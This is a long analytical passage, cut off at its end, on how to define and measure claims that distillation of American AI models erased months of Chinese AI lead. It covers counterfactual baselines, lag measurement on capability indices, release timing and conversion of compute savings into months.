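# Defining the counterfactual in claims that distillation erased months of AI lead

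## What it means to say that distillation erased months of lead

Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Chinese laboratories have trained models on text obtained by querying American ones, and several analysts credit the practice with keeping China close to the United States in AI. They usually estimate the effect in months. An Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times in October 2026 put Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models. It cited an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, put the lag at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones closely.

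Khan's estimate, applied to the range printed beside it, implies that distillation has shortened the lag by a little under three to six months. ChinaTalk's figures imply about seven months, but they cover everything a laboratory gains by staying close behind a leader, which the newsletter calls "drafting" and which includes more than distillation. The smaller number in each pair comes from comparing existing models, while the larger one describes a hypothetical case in which Chinese laboratories spent a year or more doing something else.

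In this report, the frontier is the highest capability that any laboratory has reached by a given date, on a stated measure. A follower is a laboratory, or a country's laboratories taken together, whose capability is below the frontier.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) describes the usual practice today as a way of making synthetic training data, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on the replies. The developer can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. In the dispute about lost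 lead, the teacher belongs to a rival, and the follower can use only the replies to its queries.

That limit separates current practice from classical distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer who owns the teacher can train the student to match the whole set of probabilities, by minimising

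−Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A customer who queries the teacher through an API (application programming interface, the channel through which businesses use a model) typically receives text. For each position in that text the sum then shrinks to one term, −log p_S(y), where y is the token that the teacher happened to write. If the teacher draws its tokens at random according to its own probabilities, the two objectives agree on average. But one drawn token carries far less information than the full set of probabilities, so the follower needs more text to get the same signal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from an industry body, accordingly names the number of outputs obtained as one thing that determines what the student can do, and the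 compute available to train it as another.

In Toner's account, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of a longer process. Reuters similarly judged, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that the technique can neither reproduce a leading model's full capabilities nor remove the need for advanced computing power. A follower without distillation would therefore still have its chips, its staff and the rest of its training process, but some phases would take longer or cost more. The dispute is over which phases those are.

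Much of it depends on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that comes with tests. American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to The Economist. The magazine says a follower can pick up through distillation what the leader learned through this expensive training. It cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. DeepSeek owned both models, so the experiment is evidence of how much a student model can learn from a teacher model, but it does not measure a lag between rivals.

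*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an author at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils, gives the technique a smaller role. It argues that distilled data mostly serves as starting material for the student, and that the big gains in capability come later, from the student's own reinforcement learning. The two accounts lead to different counterfactuals. If the teacher's text carries the results of the leader's reinforcement learning, a follower without that text has to repeat the work. If the text only provides a starting point, the follower needs a different one, which the essay suggests Chinese experts could write, though it would be more expensive and more trouble.

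An open-weight model could also serve as a teacher. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run it and generate data with it. The follower could still use such a model after every American company had closed its API to the follower, and "without distillation" may or may not exclude open-weight teachers too.

### Observed lag and counterfactual lag

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure how far behind a follower is. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which has to be forecast. The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. Published figures normally give the backward-looking gap. The observed lag, which is the time between the frontier reaching a capability level and the follower reaching the same level, is also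 a backward-looking measure.

The level has to be measured on a particular task or set of tasks. Graham Webster, in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, noted that some tasks require a capable model that users can run on infrastructure they choose, without the developer's permission. Chinese open-weight models are ahead for those tasks, while American models are ahead for others. Most estimates in months use an average over benchmarks, which doesn't show such differences. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

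The counterfactual lag is the lag that the follower would have had under a stated restriction on its use of frontier outputs. Write t_L for the date on which the frontier reached some level, t_F for the date on which the follower reached it, and t_F* for the date on which the follower would have reached it under the restriction. Then

observed lag = t_F − t_L

counterfactual lag = t_F* − t_L

lead erased = counterfactual lag − observed lag = t_F* − t_F

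The frontier's date cancels in the last line, so the lead erased is the delay that the follower avoided by distilling. This assumes that restricting distillation would not affect the frontier's own progress. The Economist reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, might give up about 5–7% of its revenue through its measures against distillers, which would leave it less money for chips.

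Suppose a follower is seven months behind. Distillation has erased six months of lead if the follower would otherwise have been 13 months behind, but only one month if it would otherwise have been eight months behind. Every release date and benchmark score is the same in both cases, so an analyst could not tell from even a perfect measurement of the seven-month gap how much lead distillation erased.

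The size of the effect is also easy to misread when an analyst states it as a fraction. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* presents an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. This means half of the counterfactual gap of about 13 months, or about six and a half months. The observed gap, which 80,000 Hours puts at six and a half months, would therefore double without distillation. A reader who mistakenly took half of the observed gap would put the effect at little more than three months.

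Some writers try to infer the counterfactual from the observed gap between American and Chinese models. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a consistent few months since early 2025, and that a repeated cycle of distilling and then releasing explains this better than independent innovation would. It adds that without distillation the American lead "might be far larger than seven months", but doesn't estimate how much larger.

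A steady delay has other possible causes, though. Researchers talk to each other, change employers, and rebuild results from public hints. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein structures. A small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information, so copying ideas can evidently produce a lag of that length too. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation that wants stronger protection against distillation, acknowledges that benchmark data alone cannot separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation. This warning appears in its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, beside a chart that shows the Chinese frontier moving from roughly 26 points behind on Epoch's index in September 2023 to roughly three in January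 2025.

The volume of querying does not show how many months of lead distillation erased, either. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. That count measures the effort put into collection and is compatible with a large or a modest benefit. In April, when the available counts were smaller, Toner told the Senate committee that public information left the significance of distillation for Chinese AI unclear. She thought it was unlikely to be the only factor, or even the primary one, in China's fast following.

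### Time, compute and research effort

As defined above, lead erased is a length of time. Writers also apply the idea to two other savings, often without saying that they have changed the meaning. One is compute saved, which is the computation the follower would have needed to reach the same level without the teacher's outputs. The other is research effort saved, which is the human work and trial experiments the follower avoided.

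80,000 Hours measures the gap in time and then, within two sentences, in compute, saying that closing half of it is also "like giving Chinese AI companies four times as many chips". Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), credits distillation with saving DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research and development costs, which could include both chips and salaries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes a saving in research effort, citing a former ByteDance researcher for the view that distillation lets Chinese laboratories avoid investing in their own data pipelines. None of these savings can be converted into months without an explanation of what was slowing the follower down.

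A hypothetical laboratory shows how much the quantities can differ. Its chips supply 20 units of compute a month. Training a model to a certain capability level takes 110 units (five and a half months) without a rival's outputs and 40 units (two months) with them. While the model trains, engineers build the software it will use to operate tools. Once both are finished, the laboratory needs another month to combine and test them.

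| Engineering time | Total without rival's outputs | Total with rival's outputs | Compute saved | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.5 months | 6 months | 70 units (64%) | 0.5 months |
| 2 months | 6.5 months | 3 months | 70 units (64%) | 3.5 months |

Distillation saves the same 64% of the training compute in both rows. The laboratory gains only two weeks with slow engineering, because the software would have delayed the model anyway, but three and a half months with fast engineering.

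In the first row, the laboratory can still use the 70 units it saved. If it uses them to serve customers, they never translate into months of lead. If it uses them on its next model, it may gain some time, but at a higher capability level than the one under study. Likewise, saving research effort may or may not save time. Suppose the laboratory could replace the rival's outputs by paying specialists to write worked solutions, which would take four months. If training can start without the solutions and add them later, the specialists may cost a lot of money but cause no delay. If training has to wait for them, the laboratory loses up to four months. Anyone who converts a saving into months has to know, or assume, which of these situations the follower was in.

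### What a baseline has to specify

The baseline is a full description of the hypothetical world in which the follower's use of frontier outputs is restricted. It must include answers to five questions before anyone can estimate how many months of lead distillation erased.

- Which outputs does the follower lose? A teacher can write solutions, carry out long tasks with software tools, criticise a student's attempts or grade them. The Frontier Model Forum counts critiques and grades among the things that distillers collect, and a follower that lost the solutions could still benefit from the grades.
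- Whose outputs are they, and which followers lose them? One American company may close its API while others stay open, and one Chinese laboratory may lose access that its competitors keep.
- From what date? The value of a given teacher changes. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged Claude much more valuable as a teacher of agentic behaviour (carrying out multi-step tasks with tools) than earlier versions had been, and expected the advantage to fade within months as other models improved. Data that the follower collected before the cut-off may also remain in use.
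- What may the follower use instead? The candidates include open-weight teachers, human experts, its own stronger models and more reinforcement learning.
- What else stays as it was? tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list the other things that Chinese developers draw from the United States: smuggled compute, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers, and help from American models in doing research. An estimate for distillation has to leave all of these in place.

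Khan's estimate, as printed in The Economist, concerns distillation alone, but the article gives neither a date for the cut-off nor any substitutes for distillation. Other well-known estimates change several things at once.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper says "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier capabilities by 2028 if the United States and its allies act against distillation attacks and evasion of export controls on chips, including smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. The paper specifies whose models it means (American), which followers (laboratories in China) and roughly when the action should start (now), but not what those laboratories would train on without distillation. The scenario also includes a widening gap in compute, so it does not hold access to chips constant. The figure is also a forecast for 2028, about a policy that governments had not yet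 adopted. Subtracting today's seven months from it would give five to 17 months, but it would be a mistake to call that the lead distillation has erased so far.

McGuire's claim in the Council on Foreign Relations article is broader. He writes that if the United States fully restricted China's access to American AI chips, models and chipmaking tools, it could open up a lead "measured in years, not months". Only one of these three restrictions concerns models, and it would block more than distillation, since a laboratory without access to a model also cannot use it to write code or run experiments. The article gives no starting date and lists no substitutes. Restricting chipmaking tools would affect how many chips China can produce years later, on a different schedule from the loss of an API. McGuire also credits the strategy of limiting China's compute with helping to create the present seven-month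 lead, so he attributes much of that lead to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also combines causes, attributing a possible lag of up to nine months to both tighter rules on renting chips and the crackdown on distillation.

Even with a separate estimate for chip controls alone, an analyst could not find distillation's share by subtracting that estimate from the total, because the two restrictions interact. Anthropic notes that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, and that reducing China's supply could therefore impair it. For example, a follower might be seven months behind with neither restriction, 12 with chip controls alone, 11 with distillation alone stopped, and 14 with both. Stopping distillation would then add four months if it came first and two if it came after the chip controls. The interaction could also run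 the other way. If distillation mainly helps laboratories that are short of chips, as The Economist suggests, losing it would hurt more after the chip controls, and both restrictions together might put the follower 18 months behind. Stopping distillation would then add four months if it came first and six if it came second. Anthropic and McGuire each give a total for the package but no figure for any part of it.

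## Measuring the lag by matched capability

To measure the observed lag, analysts take the follower's score on some measure and look up the first date on which the frontier reached it. Write F(t) for the highest score among all models released by date t, and suppose the follower releases a model with score s on date t_F. Then

t_L(s) = the earliest date t with F(t) ≥ s

The observed lag, t_F − t_L(s), measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier F(t_F), also depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. Suppose the frontier is 8 points ahead and gains 15 points a year, while the follower gains 10. The frontier was at the follower's level 8/15 of a year ago, or 6.4 months. The follower will need 8/10 of a year, or 9.6 months, to reach the frontier's current level. The two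 gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed.

scaling01 computed both for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Looking back, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese scores until it reached 161, an estimated score for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The trend gets there on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched that model, with a range of about nine to 14 months. Counted from Kimi K3's own release, the wait is under eight months. An analyst who set the 11 months against an older backward-looking figure of seven would report a widening gap that came only from switching definitions.

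### A worked example on Epoch's index

Existing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shift a little from one edition to the next, so both scores in a comparison should come from the same edition. In an edition from early September 2026, Epoch AI gives a score of 146.47 to DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had raised the frontier to 144.63 in March 2025, still below DeepSeek-V3.2's score. OpenAI's o3 raised it to 147.06 on 16 April 2025, so the lag is 229 days, or 7.5 months.

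An earlier edition from Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.60 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.03. DeepSeek's score is almost two points lower than in the later edition, but o3 is still the first model above it, so the lag is still 7.5 months. Combining DeepSeek's old score with Gemini's new one would put Gemini 0.03 points above DeepSeek. Gemini would then be the first model above it, and the measured lag would be eight months.

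The score is also uncertain, with Epoch's 90% interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the September edition running from 144.77 to 147.68. At the lower end, o3 is still the first model to reach the score, so the lag stays at 7.5 months. At the upper end, the score is just above those of o3 and its successor o3-pro. The first model to reach it is then GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, and the lag falls to 3.8 months. The central estimate is at the top of this range because the frontier advances in jumps, so a small change in score can shift the match to a model released months later. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the frontier models' scores (the interval for o3 is 145.34 to 148.51).

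Applying the same procedure to other Chinese models in the September edition gives the following lags. The last column shows how many points each model was behind the frontier on the day it was released.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | First frontier model to reach that score | Lag (months) | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.59 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
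| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.72 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.47 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.00 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.24 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Kimi K3's interval, 154.74 to 159.70, gives lags of 7.1 and 2.8 months at its two ends.

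The formula is one of several ways to handle the jumps between frontier models, and it gives the shortest lag because it counts from the next frontier model above the follower. For Kimi K3, the next frontier model below is GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and counting from that date gives 5.3 months. Drawing a straight line between the models above and below gives 4.9 months. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line through each country's frontier releases and measure the distance between the lines. This gave 6.1 months, using a preliminary, lower score for Kimi K3. Trend lines smooth out chance differences in release timing, but they would also hide a real break in the trend, and people wanted to know whether there was one when Kimi K3 appeared.

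### Why the published figures differ

Epoch calculates the lag for each day since 2023, and the average is seven months. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and counts the time since the leading American model was last at or below its score, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap therefore grows by a day every day between Chinese releases. If a follower released a new best model every three months, the daily average would be about a month and a half longer than the lag on release days. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

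Epoch AI reports that open-weight models lagged closed frontier models by an average of only four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch used a more lenient rule for this figure than for the earlier seven months, so the two figures don't show that China almost halved its lag, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. For the later figure, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, re-estimated the scores each time, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher would raise the average to six months. Epoch compares the four months with its earlier finding of three months for open-weight models between January 2023 and October 2025, which suggests that the lag had grown slightly.

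The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models itself. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. CAISI estimates capability from individual test questions. Its statistical model assumes that the probability of model i solving question j is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ_i is the model's capability, δ_j is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted this to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and drew trend lines through the frontier models of each country.

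Much of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's four to six comes from the choice of follower. The two measures agree on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch's scores put it 8.5 months behind, and GPT-5 is again the matching model. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, but Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, scored higher on Epoch's index and was only five months behind. If the follower is China as a whole, the lag should come from its best model on the chosen measure, and an evaluator who has tested only some of the candidates may overstate the lag.

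The choice of benchmarks has an even larger effect. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. V4 Pro also beat Opus 4.6 on CAISI's mathematics tests, scoring 97% against 92% on one of them. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% against Opus 4.6's 60%. DeepSeek's two-month lag is probably the less reliable figure, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish, while CAISI committed to its set before seeing any results.

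### Which capability

A single lag for "AI" averages over tasks on which the follower may be level, months behind or more than half a year behind. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on rankings by Arena, a company that asks people to compare models' answers. Kimi K3 had come first in front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of a website. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No earlier model had reached that rating, so Kimi K3 led on this task and had no lag to measure.

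Kimi K3 ranked lower on broader measures. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. From the same index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months between trend lines. scaling01 treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness because agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight. On the ECI, the lag is 4.4 months. In research-level mathematics, it is more than seven months, since Kimi K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch's FrontierMath problems. Depending on the measure, an analyst could therefore report a lag of anywhere from zero to more than seven months for the same model in the same week.

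ChinaTalk considers agentic coding the area where China is closest to the United States and has probably gained most from following it. If so, the lag will be shorter when measured on agentic coding than on a general index, and any lead that distillation erased should be easier to see there. But the gap also varies between coding benchmarks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On the private PortBench, the scores were 42% and 61%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

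Developers can train towards public tests, whether or not they distil. Epoch lists this as one reason its four-month figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi placed the model's preliminary ECI exactly on the earlier Chinese trend, and thought that, after correcting for benchmarks that overstate its ability, its practical performance might be about what one would expect for its size.

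#### The dispute over select benchmarks

The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that models built through unauthorised distillation do not reproduce the full performance of the original, but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. If that is right, the observed lag is shorter on popular benchmarks than on most other work, and an estimate based on those benchmarks would overstate how much of the lead in general capability was erased.

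Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently. He compared Opus 4.6 with GLM 5.1, a Z.ai model that critics accuse of distilling it, on ten tests that require a model to find and exploit a security flaw by itself. His team had discovered the flaws, one of which let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws weren't public, so Z.ai could not have trained on the answers. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, as did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which critics also suspect of distilling Opus 4.6. The previous large Qwen model had scored well on public benchmarks but failed badly on these tests, which is the pattern the White House describes.

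Ten scenarios is a small sample, and Lebovic says they do not represent everything a model can do. He also notes that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.1. Safeguards might explain part of the result. CAISI switches off the system-level safeguards of American models before measuring their capabilities, because a model that refuses a task looks like one that cannot do it. A comparison that left the safeguards on would favour the Chinese models. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM 5.1, to be similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, so GLM 5.1 is unlikely to have a general advantage over Opus 4.6.

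Still, Lebovic's tests are enough to refute the idea that a distilled model can match its alleged teacher only on well-known benchmarks. CAISI's results also show that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, lagged less in cybersecurity than overall. It matched a model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, a lag of about four months, and one from December 2025 in overall capability, a lag of about six months.

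Kimi K3 shows the opposite pattern, so Chinese models are not consistently weak or strong at cybersecurity. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Across 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best models achieved for 20 on average. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

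### Release dates and models kept inside the laboratory

Epoch dates models by their public release, but a laboratory has a capability from the moment its model is ready. If the leader waits h_L months before releasing a model and the follower waits h_F, then

lag between finished models = lag between releases + h_L − h_F

Only the difference between the two waiting times matters. ChinaTalk argues that American laboratories wait longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Its author adds two months to Epoch's seven as a personal judgement, without calculating the figure. This amounts to assuming that American laboratories wait two months longer than Chinese ones. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for about one month.

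Such corrections can vary widely, judging by the few known dates. Epoch's earlier table gives o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024, almost four months before OpenAI made the model available. Counting from December would lengthen DeepSeek-V3.2's lag from 7.5 to 11.4 months, if the version OpenAI presented then was already as capable as the one it released. The correction for Kimi K3 might be much smaller. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Its estimated score of 161 already put it above Kimi K3's level, but GPT-5.4 Pro reached that level publicly only nine days later, on 5 March, so the lag grows only from 4.4 to 4.7 months. It would grow further if OpenAI had also held GPT-5.4 Pro back for some time, and shrink if Moonshot had finished Kimi K3 well before July.

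Analysts sometimes have to choose even the release date. Epoch's tables list three dates for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March, 31 March and 9 April), depending on the edition and on whether the date refers to publication or to a particular version. When a follower is matched to that model, the choice of date can change the measured lag by half a month, even if all the scores stay the same.

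### How the frontier's speed changes the number of months

A gap in points becomes a gap in months when the analyst divides it by the frontier's speed:

lag in months = 12 × (gap in points ÷ frontier's gain in points per year)

A follower that is 8 points behind has a lag of 6.4 months if the frontier gains 15 points a year and 3.2 months if it gains 30. Once the frontier has been gaining at the faster rate for a while, the lag will have halved, even though the follower has only kept pace and is still 8 points behind.

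DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-R1, in the table of Chinese models, are a more extreme case. Both were three points behind the frontier at release, but V2's lag was 13.8 months and R1's was 1.1 months. The frontier had hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, so V2's score matched that of a very old model. By January 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had raised the frontier by several points within a few months. R1's lag is also shorter than the four-month minimum that Epoch reported from an earlier edition, which is another reason to recompute lags from a single set of scores.

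Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in frontier progress to April 2024. Since September 2024 the frontier has gained 14 points a year. Comparing a lag from 2024 with one from 2026 therefore mixes the follower's progress with a change in the leader's speed. Attributing the lag's whole fall from 14 months to four or five to distillation would count that acceleration as lead erased.

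When the frontier accelerates, the lag in months can also stay constant for a time while the gap in points widens. Suppose the frontier speeds up from 15 to 30 points a year while a follower 8 points behind continues at 15. For the next 6.4 months, the follower reaches scores that the frontier passed at its old speed, so the lag stays at 6.4 months even as the gap doubles from 8 to 16 points. The lag starts to grow only after that.

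### From the observed lag to lead erased

An error in the frontier's date doesn't affect the estimate of lead erased, as long as both lags contain it, because that date cancels in the formula. For instance, if American laboratories hold their models back for two months and the analyst dates everything by release, the observed and counterfactual lags are both two months too short, but their difference is correct. The effect also cancels if the frontier reached a benchmark unusually early or late.

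The counterfactual lag and the observed lag often come from different sources. The Institute for Progress, as ChinaTalk explains, derives its counterfactual gap of 13 months from America's advantage in compute. (Converting compute into months is a separate problem.) Subtracting Epoch's average observed lag of seven months gives six months of lead erased. Adding ChinaTalk's two extra months for internal models raises the observed lag to nine months and lowers the lead erased to four. Using Epoch's four-month lag for open-weight models instead raises the lead erased to nine. The three results differ only in the observed lag, not in anything about distillation. Any error in the observed lag changes the lead erased by the same number of months in the opposite direction, because the 13 months do not come from release dates or the same benchmarks and so cannot contain a matching error to cancel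 it.

An analyst can avoid the subtraction by directly estimating how long losing distillation would delay the follower and adding that delay to the observed lag, as ChinaTalk does. An error in the observed lag then affects the counterfactual lag but not the estimate of the lead erased. The delay and the observed lag must still refer to the same capability, so months that a follower saved in agentic coding cannot simply be added to a lag on a general index.

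## Compute saved and how it is converted into months

The delay a follower avoids by distilling depends on how much compute it saves and how long it would otherwise have needed to obtain that compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP) used this approach to estimate that distillation closes about half of the gap between American and Chinese models. The estimate depends on a ratio of American to Chinese compute, a growth rate used to convert ratios into months, and experiments that DeepSeek ran on small models.

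### Which computation distillation can replace

Part of the compute saved is in generating training examples. Developers run a strong model over large amounts of raw data to process and refine it. Interconnects describes most distillation as this kind of work, which uses a lot of compute to get a few high-quality tokens. When a rival owns the strong model, the work runs on the rival's chips, and the follower spends money instead of using its own compute.

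Distillation saves more compute in reinforcement learning (RL), because a model learning by trial and error has to find good solutions before it can learn from them. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 attempts needs 200 attempts on average for each success, while a teacher that solves it half the time needs two. A student trained on the teacher's solutions will succeed more often from the start, so its own RL will need less compute.

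Alibaba reported a measurement of compute saved by distillation in its Qwen3 technical report. It started with an eight-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). Alibaba also had the small model attempt problems and adjusted its token probabilities towards the stronger model's, which raised the score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the compute. However, Alibaba owned both models, and a follower that buys text from a rival doesn't normally receive the rival's full probabilities.

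Distillation can also make some failed experiments unnecessary. Epoch AI estimated that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs of released models. A follower can skip some of this work if a rival's outputs show what a good solution looks like. But the outputs don't reveal how the rival designed its network or mixed its pretraining data, so the follower still has to experiment with both.

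The follower must also pretrain the student, which means training it to predict a very large body of text. The follower then has to train the student on the teacher's outputs and usually run RL. In coding, for example, ChinaTalk explains that Chinese laboratories can train on an American model's code and actions and then run their own RL.

A hypothetical budget shows how the unavoidable work limits the saving. The same model reaches the same level in both columns.

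| Use of compute | Units without rival's outputs | Units with rival's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30 | 30 |
| Generating training examples | 10 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40 | 15 |
| Failed experiments | 20 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Cutting the total from 100 units to 60 makes the follower's compute go about 1.7 times as far. For it to go four times as far, the total would have to fall to 25 units, which is less than pretraining alone uses. Even if distillation removed all the compute except pretraining, the follower's compute would go only 3.3 times as far.

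The saving can exceed this limit if a distilled student reaches a level that the same model could never have reached through its own RL. Without distillation, the follower would then have needed a larger model and more pretraining. The relevant saving is the compute needed for that larger model minus the compute used for the distilled one, and it can be much greater than the compute the skipped steps would have used. An analyst who reports a compute saving should say which comparison they used.

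The saving shortens the lag only if the follower uses the freed compute to build better models. Epoch AI adds that the follower must also gain more from the saving than the leader does. Frontier laboratories gain less from distillation because they have no stronger model to learn from.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The accounts of IFP's estimate in ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours are second-hand. Together they give the following steps.

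1. American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, including the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China. IFP calibrated this figure on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.
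4. China should therefore be about 6.5 months behind, which is the observed lag that 80,000 Hours reports.

Neither account gives the growth rate behind the 13 months, the calculation behind the 6.5, or an uncertainty range. ChinaTalk says that other estimates are roughly similar, with "somewhat high variance". The agreement in the last step is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because 6.5 months is all that remains after subtracting the observed lag from 13, which leaves no months to attribute to the other ways a follower learns from a leader.

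*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), also from IFP, puts Chinese and open-weight models around eight months behind the frontier. This longer observed lag would leave five months for distillation and everything else.

The second author of that IFP report is Saif Khan, who is also the source of the estimate in The Economist that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate is probably not independent of IFP's, so counting both would probably count the same work twice. In August 2026, the host of *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues summarising the report, introduced Khan as a member of IFP. By October, *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, the Hindustan Times reprint of the Economist article, listed him at the Centre for Technology & Statecraft. His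 estimate is very close to the report's, which has the gap doubling from 6.5 to 13 months. Khan may have done a new calculation, but the article doesn't describe one.

### From a compute ratio to a number of months

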